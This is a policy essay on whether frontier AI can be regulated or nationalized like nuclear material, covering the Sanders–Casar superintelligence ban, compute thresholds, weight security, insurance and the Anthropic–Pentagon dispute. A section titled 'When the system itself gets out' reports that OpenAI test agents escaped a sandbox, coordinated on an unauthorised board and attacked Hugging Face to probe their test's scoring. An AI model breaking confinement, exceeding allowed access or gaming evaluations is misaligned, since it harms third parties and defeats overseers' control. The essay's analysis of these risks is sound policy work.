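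Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) on 3 September 2026 and published it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic. In an interview transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar cites the international agreements of the Cold War as his precedent.

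Despite its title, most of the bill sets up a permit system. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules. Developers would have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing it. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, developers would also need a federal charter and have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

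| | Sanders–Casar bill | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Chartered private firms | State monopoly on fissionable material and production plants | Licensed private firms own reactors; the state keeps weapons |
| Before building | Firm submits a plan | Private firms may build only small research facilities | Construction permit |
| Before use | Approval for deployment | No licence for plants that produce fissionable material | Operating licence |
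| Inspection | Access to systems, staff and facilities | Frequent inspection of contractors and exempt research | Inspection by the licensing agency |
| Strongest sanction on a firm | Loss of charter and forfeiture | Loss of material and contracts | Loss of licence |

The bill is therefore much closer to the 1954 model than to the 1946 one. A company would keep its weights and run its own models as long as it had permission. The state would take custody mainly as a punishment, by making a company surrender its technology for destruction.

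Sanders and Casar would classify AI systems as advanced based on training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. This is not high by 2026 standards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure as a sign that a model may pose "systemic risk". In 1946, Congress set its limit at the amount of material needed for a bomb, which followed from the physics of the weapon, even if the exact amount was secret. A count of operations measures how much computation went into training a model, and no particular danger begins at 10^25.

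### The pause and the ban

Development of advanced systems would stop until the new department had staff and rules. Neither nuclear law included such a pause. The Atomic Energy Commission assumed control five months after Truman signed the Act, but it inherited working plants and people who knew how to run them. A new AI department would have to recruit from universities or from the companies whose work it had paused before anyone could apply to resume development. A President could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, even if safety research had progressed.

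The permanent ban on superintelligence differs from a state monopoly because nobody could lawfully have the technology. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, proposes to forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy it. The definition of those words would determine whether the ban applied to the Pentagon as well as to OpenAI. In 1946 Congress defined "persons" to exclude the Atomic Energy Commission. The nearest precedent in purpose is the plan to destroy the last smallpox virus, which governments have endorsed and postponed since the 1990s. But scientists had isolated and studied that virus, while superintelligence is still hypothetical, so regulators would have to recognise it from a definition.

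The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. The early summary from Sanders and Casar covered systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Removing "match" means the ban no longer covers a system that is only as good as people. Someone must still decide which people to compare with and how many domains count as "most".

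A further ban on "precursor" capabilities may reach existing models. According to Roll Call, these capabilities include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar has promised that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". But researchers have gotten several released models to deceive people in tests, so his promise depends on regulators reading "deceive" narrowly. The department could require companies to remove such a capability, but regulators would need a reliable test to know that it was gone.

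Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to decision-makers and others who acted recklessly. Sanders and Casar describe the penalties as similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but federal law punishes making a nuclear weapon more harshly. Since 2004, doing so without authority has carried at least 25 years in prison, the same minimum as for keeping smallpox virus.

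### Narrower bills

Other legislators want federal oversight without a ban. Representative Luz Rivas introduced a bill in June 2026 *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (wtfvote.us, 2026). In the previous Congress, a group of senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department (U.S. Congress). In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models.

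The FRONTIER Act, written by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would rely on outside auditors and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Trahan's office, an earlier draft provided for "independent verification organizations" and gave a permanent legal basis to the government's existing centre for AI testing. This resembles a mixture of federal inspection and the nuclear industry's inspection of itself. It would transfer no property, and private bodies would do most of the routine checking.

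### Influence without ownership

Some writers use "soft nationalization" for government control that stops short of taking a company over. In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis used the phrase for a wide set of tools that officials could combine as AI became more important to national security. These included security requirements, tests, contracts and government stakes. The phrase is misleading if nationalization means a transfer of ownership, but it is a useful reminder that a government can decide a great deal about a company's product while shareholders still own the company.

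The Pentagon tested how far such influence goes in its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he might label it a risk to the military supply chain or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders.

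Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The company refused. The government never used the Defense Production Act, and it is doubtful whether the law would have worked. The government ordinarily uses it to get an existing product delivered faster, but the Pentagon wanted Claude without its restrictions, which might have meant making Anthropic train a different model. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued, and a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeal court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

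The dispute was about who could decide how the technology was used. Anthropic used its contract to limit what the government could do with Claude, whereas DuPont made plutonium for the Army but had no say in whether the Army would use it. Under state ownership, Anthropic could not have set those limits. Its position was the more cautious one, so anyone who supports nationalization on safety grounds has to explain who would impose similar limits on the state. Private ownership was not a dependable safeguard either, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier within hours.

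The administration has asked for less on public safety. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which frontier developers share models with the government before releasing them (also mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Officials can learn about a model this way, but developers can legally decline to take part. Under the 1954 Act, by contrast, it was an offence for a utility to load fuel without an operating licence.

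On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that he described the companies as agreeing to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Casar had already objected that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. The nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO, is the closest to an exception, but a regulator and an insurer back it, and the companies that signed the accord face no such pressure.

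### The case against state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both state ownership and broad permit systems. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that serious attempts to control computing worldwide would require intrusive surveillance and give governments dangerous powers. Supporters of permits can answer that they want to inspect only a few very large data centres, but this answer holds only if dangerous models continue to need such data centres.

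The nuclear record supports his concern about government power more than advocates of a monopoly usually admit. The Atomic Energy Commission hid its releases and experiments from the people it exposed. The Soviet state also turned smallpox into a weapon. Schneier and Sanders would reply that a few executives now have similar power without any voters to answer to. This is a fair criticism of the present arrangement, but democratic control of a national laboratory requires that legislators and the public can find out what it is doing, and a laboratory building militarily useful AI would have strong reasons for secrecy.

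The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), another think tank, objects mainly that the proposed ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI. Its president, Daniel Castro, called the ban a profound mistake because such AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. This only partly answers the objection, because the benefits Castro describes would come from the more capable systems that the bill would delay. The sponsors need to argue that those systems would be too dangerous despite their benefits, or that existing systems can provide most of the same benefits.

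President Trump objects because the United States is competing with China. He told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and rejected international control. A country that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and Congress opened reactors to private firms in 1954 largely because it feared that other countries would be first. Sanders and Casar would use diplomacy and export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the industry, reject a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors could reply that winning superintelligence has little value if nobody can control it. This is a persuasive argument against racing to build superintelligence, but a weaker one against developing ordinary military and commercial AI, where a lead has obvious value.

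Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, criticized the bill without rejecting its aim. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

### After the November elections

The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress of 2026, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The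 roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

By 1 December the Democrats had not settled on a plan for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer, re-elected that day as the Democrats' Senate leader, had not taken a position on a joint committee. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus to help write AI bills.

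The narrower bills seemed to be moving first. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, require more reporting of safety incidents, and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government to have the power to stop deployment of catastrophically risky models.

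In November legislators from both parties also tried to add export restrictions on the chips used to train AI to the yearly defence bill, with support from Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from accessing them remotely. The proposal would extend state control over an important input, but American companies could still buy the chips and train what they like.

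The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if every Democrat in the new Senate supported it, they would need four Republicans to reach the sixty votes usually required to end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that is up to 31 more votes than Democrats will have in the House and 11 more than they will have in the Senate.

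## Whether frontier AI can be confined as plutonium and smallpox virus were

Proposals for state control of frontier AI, whether through permits or public ownership, assume that officials can find the technology and keep others from getting it. Officials could do this with plutonium because it came only from large, costly plants, and someone who stole a little could not use it to make more. Smallpox virus multiplies from a sample, but by 1984 only two laboratories still had official stocks. Frontier AI is most like plutonium while a developer is training a model, but the trained model is easier to reproduce than either plutonium or the virus.

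### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips running together for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that this dependence on scarce, visible equipment makes nuclear controls a reasonable model. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the NPT is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) He thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas six to 59 companies make each dual-use good on the main international control list for nuclear exports.

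Even critics of the nuclear model accept that the industry is this concentrated. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* explains that Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while the American company Nvidia dominates chip design.

The data centres are also hard to hide, and a university could not pay for one. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Belfield thought a single training run in 2030 might need five times as much power. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware.

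Belfield would use the chips to enforce a permit system. Governments would register each advanced chip and let companies accumulate large numbers only if they accepted oversight. Inspectors could audit data centres and send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run, without revealing anything about the content of the work.

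This is a real chokepoint, but unlike the one Congress controlled in 1946, most of it lies abroad. Much of the Manhattan Project's uranium ore came from the Belgian Congo, but the plants that turned it into bomb material were on American soil and already belonged to the government. Congress cannot nationalize TSMC's factories in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands, though it can restrict exports and ask allies to do the same. Belfield's count of suppliers also compares chips with nuclear equipment, much of which has ordinary industrial uses, rather than with plutonium itself, which very few countries could make.

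AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But a frontier developer needs thousands of chips and the electricity to run them, so smuggling weakens the chokepoint without removing it. Baker, whose study Hatz also cites, is more hopeful. He compared AI treaties with nuclear arms control and concluded that checking compliance might be no harder than the nuclear problems inspectors have already solved, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

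But the chokepoint may not last. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to try. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if training methods improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Even the nuclear chokepoint only slowed determined governments. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Russian by Minval Politika, points out that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs. Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost, and South Korea and Taiwan because of American pressure.

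### Copying the finished model

A state with enough plutonium for one bomb has to make more before it can build a second, which at Hanford's expected output meant about two weeks' work by an enormous plant. Copying an AI model requires only a file transfer. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, which a gigabit internet connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Running the full model takes around sixteen data-centre chips, far fewer than Moonshot needed to train it.

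The theft of weights is also easier to miss than the theft of plutonium. A careful inventory can reveal missing plutonium, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. The owner can watch for large outgoing transfers and limit how fast data leaves the building, but has to catch the theft as it happens. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out the intelligence service of a major power would take a higher level.

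The best protection for model weights, as for smallpox virus, is to have few holders and guard them well. Governments could in principle require this for unpublished frontier weights. But the two smallpox laboratories use their virus only for occasional research, whereas an AI company runs many copies of its model, often in several data centres, to serve its customers. Keeping the weights in one or two guarded buildings would probably mean giving up much of that business. It would also not stop someone else from training an equivalent model, just as locking up smallpox virus does not stop a capable laboratory from building a poxvirus from synthetic DNA.

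Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can confine them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts weights with reactors, fuel and centrifuges, which intelligence agencies can often notice crossing a border. It adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of new data.

### How far behind open-weight models are

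If one state controlled the most advanced models, everyone else could still use open-weight ones, so the case for a monopoly depends partly on how far those lag behind. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

The gap in late 2026 is harder to express in months. In September, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of capabilities. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models. This substantial gap may mean that the lag has grown beyond three months. But the highest closed score was only 53 at the start of September, so the comparison depends heavily on who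 has just released a model. Benchmark scores may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, since developers can tune models for well-known tests.

Suppose Congress nationalized the American companies, and one of their models reached a dangerous level of capability in January 2028. If downloadable models lagged six months behind, anyone could get a comparable one by July. The government would have had a six-month lead, compared with the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test. That lead could still be valuable if the government used it to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

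A monopoly might also lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, and they would lose that source if the American government stopped selling access. Tighter chip controls could slow them further. But these measures would only delay foreign developers. A lasting monopoly would need China's agreement above all, because Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models. China might have reason to agree, because anyone can use a dangerous open-weight model against Chinese targets too.

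### A threshold that keeps falling

In 1946 Congress exempted research facilities that were too small to make enough material for a bomb. That amount has a physical minimum, because a chain reaction dies out if there is too little material. The Nagasaki bomb used about six kilograms of plutonium, and the Department of Energy has since declassified the statement that four kilograms can be enough, so the published figure has fallen by only a third.

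Nobody knows of a comparable lower bound on the training compute needed for a given AI capability. As researchers improve their methods and data, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose that a capability takes 10^25 operations today, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it will be:

10^25 ÷ r^t

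If the requirement falls threefold each year, after three years it will be 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. If it falls sixfold each year, it will be 10^25 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22. The table also gives the number of chips that could do the training in three months, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is roughly what a developer can get from Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

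| Years from now | Operations at 3x a year | Chips needed | Operations at 6x a year | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 530 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 350 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 |

At the slower rate, the training run would be about as large as OpenAI's for GPT-3 in 2020, and at the faster rate it would fit on two ordinary AI servers.

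Both rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from 5.3 down to 1.8 a year. Over three years, those limits would reduce 10^25 operations to between 6.8 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24. A sixfold rate is slightly above that range, but the data stopped in 2023 and did not cover more recent ways of improving a model after its main training, so the true rate could now be higher.

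The table may also overstate how much small developers will benefit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains came from methods that save a lot of compute only in large training runs. If so, the compute needed for modest runs has fallen more slowly.

Regulators can keep a compute threshold current for new training runs by revising it every year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, they could cut the threshold to a third each year, and start somewhat lower to allow for the months between revisions. They would still have to estimate the rate of decline, and they might learn that their estimate was too low only after someone had trained a capable model with less compute than expected. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI rules, warns that federal rule-making may be too slow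 for this field.

But no revision can recall a model that has already been published. A developer can also add capabilities to a model with open weights using far less computation than the original training took, so a limit on new training runs might not apply. Lowering the threshold as training needs less computation would also make the permit system much larger. A threshold that a developer could reach with fifteen chips would cover university departments and thousands of companies, and inspectors could no longer find them by looking for unusual buildings or power use.

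Belfield would instead raise the threshold. He writes that regulators intend it to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest systems. This makes sense if new dangers usually appear first in those systems, because officials would then have time to prepare before cheaper versions arrived. A rising threshold can support early warning and licensing at the frontier, but it can't keep a particular capability confined, because capabilities that once required a permit become available without one.

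### Keeping methods secret

The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls largely because researchers discover better methods and share them. A government that wanted to slow this decline might try to classify AI research, as Congress did with atomic research when it created the category of restricted data. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

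Physicists began nuclear secrecy before there was a state project. Leo Szilard was perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use the results. Probably the most important withheld paper, described in an official history of classification that Mark and Scher quote, showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The American government then took over secrecy along with the rest of the work. It could do so easily because, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, it started and oversaw the whole bomb project and understood the science.

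AI developed much more openly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a model to reason through problems in steps. Leading American companies now reveal much less about their newest models, so a government could still protect some valuable methods, but researchers abroad already know the published ones.

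Scholars disagree about how much secrecy achieved even in the nuclear case. Hatz reports that Grace found Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. She also cites Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying that important ideas would leak from an AI project even with the security of Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. The graphite case shows that withholding a single result can matter, but the secrecy worked there because a rival made a mistake that a published paper would have corrected.

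The First Amendment's protection of free speech is another obstacle in the United States. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published, and Mark and Scher expect them to treat the classification of privately conducted AI research as one. The government would then have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the test from the Pentagon Papers case. A judge accepted such an argument about the hydrogen bomb in the *Progressive* case of 1979, but no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

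When the government made that argument about nuclear weapons, everyone knew what the weapons could do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destructive power. Security incidents in 2026 have given the government better evidence of danger, but probably not enough to show that a particular research paper would cause immediate and irreparable harm. University research would have the strongest protection, and courts might protect commercial research less.

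The law on computer code is also unsettled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal court held that source code, the form that programmers read and write, is speech. An appeal court agreed in 1999 but did not extend the principle to object code, the version that machines run. That decision never became binding. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, because people discuss and refine them, but not the weights, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas.

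If they are right, Congress could more easily require a permit to release weights than censor a paper on training methods. The permit system might still count as a restraint on speech, because language models produce text. It would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government had to justify any refusal. Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. The Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent, and this precedent would help the government defend rules against future dangers from AI.

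A state project would largely avoid these limits for its own staff. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former intelligence officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publishing them. So nationalization would make it easier to keep the project's discoveries secret, but scientists outside the project, especially those abroad, could still publish the same ideas.

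### Releasing a model to the public

AI companies make money by distributing their models, which governments do not do with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons discusses this difference in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026). She cites two other experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful model that users can improve and apply to almost any task.

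This is true of open-weight models, but less so of models that a company keeps on its own servers. Customers of a hosted model do not get the weights, and the company can refuse dangerous requests or close an account. This is a little like selling electricity from a reactor without handing over the fuel, except that electricity does not give its buyers new expertise. A hosted model can help someone attack a computer network without that person ever having the weights.

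The nearest nuclear counterpart to open release may be Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States supplied other countries with research reactors, some of them fuelled with highly enriched uranium. It later worried that this uranium could be used in bombs and spent decades retrieving much of it. A government that regretted the release of an open-weight model would have no similar way to retrieve the copies.

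Gibbons also compares the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She considers both arrangements dangerously concentrated. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer mainly to investors. Gibbons wants rules that bind every developer, because one company's restraint does little if another releases a similar model.

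### When the system itself gets out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help with their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

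Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The organisation with custody of the hazard was not the first to notice its escape, as was also true of the anthrax letters and the live spores from Dugway.

Unlike plutonium or smallpox virus, an AI agent can search for a way out of confinement, trying one route after another and sharing what works with other agents. A virus can escape and multiply, but its properties change little from day to day, so engineers can design filters and airlocks around them. An AI agent is more like an employee who has access to a secure laboratory and can study its safeguards, so the relevant nuclear experience is protection against insiders.

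Gibbons concludes that "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under proper control, looks much easier to achieve for those weapons than for advanced AI. Her remedies include more secure test environments, delays before releasing more capable models, and strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

The incident was serious, but it did not show that advanced models cannot be confined. OpenAI's test environment had weaknesses, and a better one might have contained the model. If a model copied its own weights to a computer its developer does not control, that would also be much harder to reverse than a break-in at another company. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the same *Foreign Affairs* essay, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases of models leaving test environments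 and reaching the internet without permission. None had caused large-scale damage.

The Hugging Face attack is also weak evidence for state ownership. A government laboratory would have to test the same dangerous abilities and could make the same mistakes. It might isolate the agents better, but a regulator could require a private company to do that too.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

According to Hatz's 2025 review, the most common objections to the comparison are that AI is software, that it changes quickly, and that private companies dominate its development. Critics also point to its wide range of uses and the lack of an agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many of the scholars she reviewed therefore reject a direct copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

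In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that people reach for historical comparisons when they are uncertain and usually pick ones with a comforting ending, such as an arms race that governments managed to control. This is a fair warning to anyone who remembers nuclear policy as a success, but it applies less to people who study the nuclear record for its failures, which include secret releases of radiation and several close calls with war.

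Defenders of the analogy have a good reply to many of these objections, which is that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still help researchers find a better one. Hatz gives the example of researchers who concluded that inspectors would struggle to monitor software and so turned to controlling chips. Belfield's proposals can withstand the objection that AI is intangible, because he would regulate the equipment. The falling cost of training is a bigger problem for them, because it reduces the amount of equipment a developer needs.

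AI Frontiers mainly objects that a nuclear-style export cartel needs an input that nobody else can obtain, and AI has none as dependable as plutonium. It recommends learning instead from bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The objection counts heavily against confining AI to one state, but much less against the nuclear licensing that Congress introduced in 1954, which resembles the regulation of aircraft and medicines and does not require keeping the technology out of private hands.

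In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international institutions. The Hugging Face attack supports their view, since American rules on testing could have applied to OpenAI without a treaty. But those rules would not apply to a foreign company that publishes its model weights, so confining a dangerous capability would still require agreement between governments.

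## Whether AI's losses, ownership and military value match the precedents

Even if governments could agree to confine frontier AI, they would still need a reason to remove it from private control. Congress had several in 1946, since the bomb had obvious military value, the state already owned the plants, and nobody was selling atomic power. In 1957, fear of losses too large to insure led Congress to back private reactors with public money.

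### What insurers will cover

Like utilities in 1955, AI developers can't buy as much insurance as they want. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes the head of Testudo, an AI insurer. He thinks the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy with a $50 million limit that covers errors by AI models. Developers also hold ordinary liability and cyber policies, and some people in the industry want a federal backstop.

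When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The low coverage limits that insurers offer are better evidence of this than the warning, because lawyers list even unlikely risks in such filings to protect the company from lawsuits.

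Measured against a plausible large loss, AI cover is about as thin as reactor cover.

| Hazard | Private cover | Loss for comparison | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, 1957 | $60 million | $7 billion (Brookhaven's worst case) | 0.9% |
| One reactor site, 2025 | $500 million | $90 billion (Fukushima) | 0.6% |
| AI model errors, 2026 | $50 million | $10 billion (NotPetya) | 0.5% |

NotPetya was a 2017 cyberattack that did not involve AI, though an AI agent might cause something similar. The estimate of its cost comes from *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). The AI row is rougher than the others because Munich Re is one company and a developer could combine several policies, whereas $60 million was the most the whole market would offer in 1957.

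Insurers are also retreating from smaller AI risks. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that under the broadest exclusion, a company's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury arising from generative AI. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says more and more insurers are asking state regulators to let them use these forms. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026.

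Those filings make the retreat look larger than it is. Insurers may never apply the exclusions they file, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far. The law firm Jones Day found in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many AI losses still fall under traditional policies. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Most everyday AI harms therefore remain insurable for now, and the serious shortage is in cover for very large losses.

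AI is harder to insure than reactors in one respect. A reactor accident damages one site, and insurers can spread that loss over many companies. Thousands of businesses use the same AI model, so one fault could harm them all at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at Aon, thinks insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not a thousand or ten thousand related claims from one developer's error. A thousand claims of that size would total $400 billion.

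Trout points out that insurers can stress-test a live AI system quite cheaply, unlike a nuclear power plant. No AI accident has yet matched the scale of Fukushima, so the comparison between AI and nuclear losses rests on forecasts, as it did for reactors in 1957, and on the coverage that insurers refuse to sell.

### Compulsory insurance and a state insurer

Cristian Trout defends the nuclear liability cap and wants lawmakers to adapt it to AI. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, he proposes making developers alone liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to insure against them. He doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and thinks it would mainly make developers do less.

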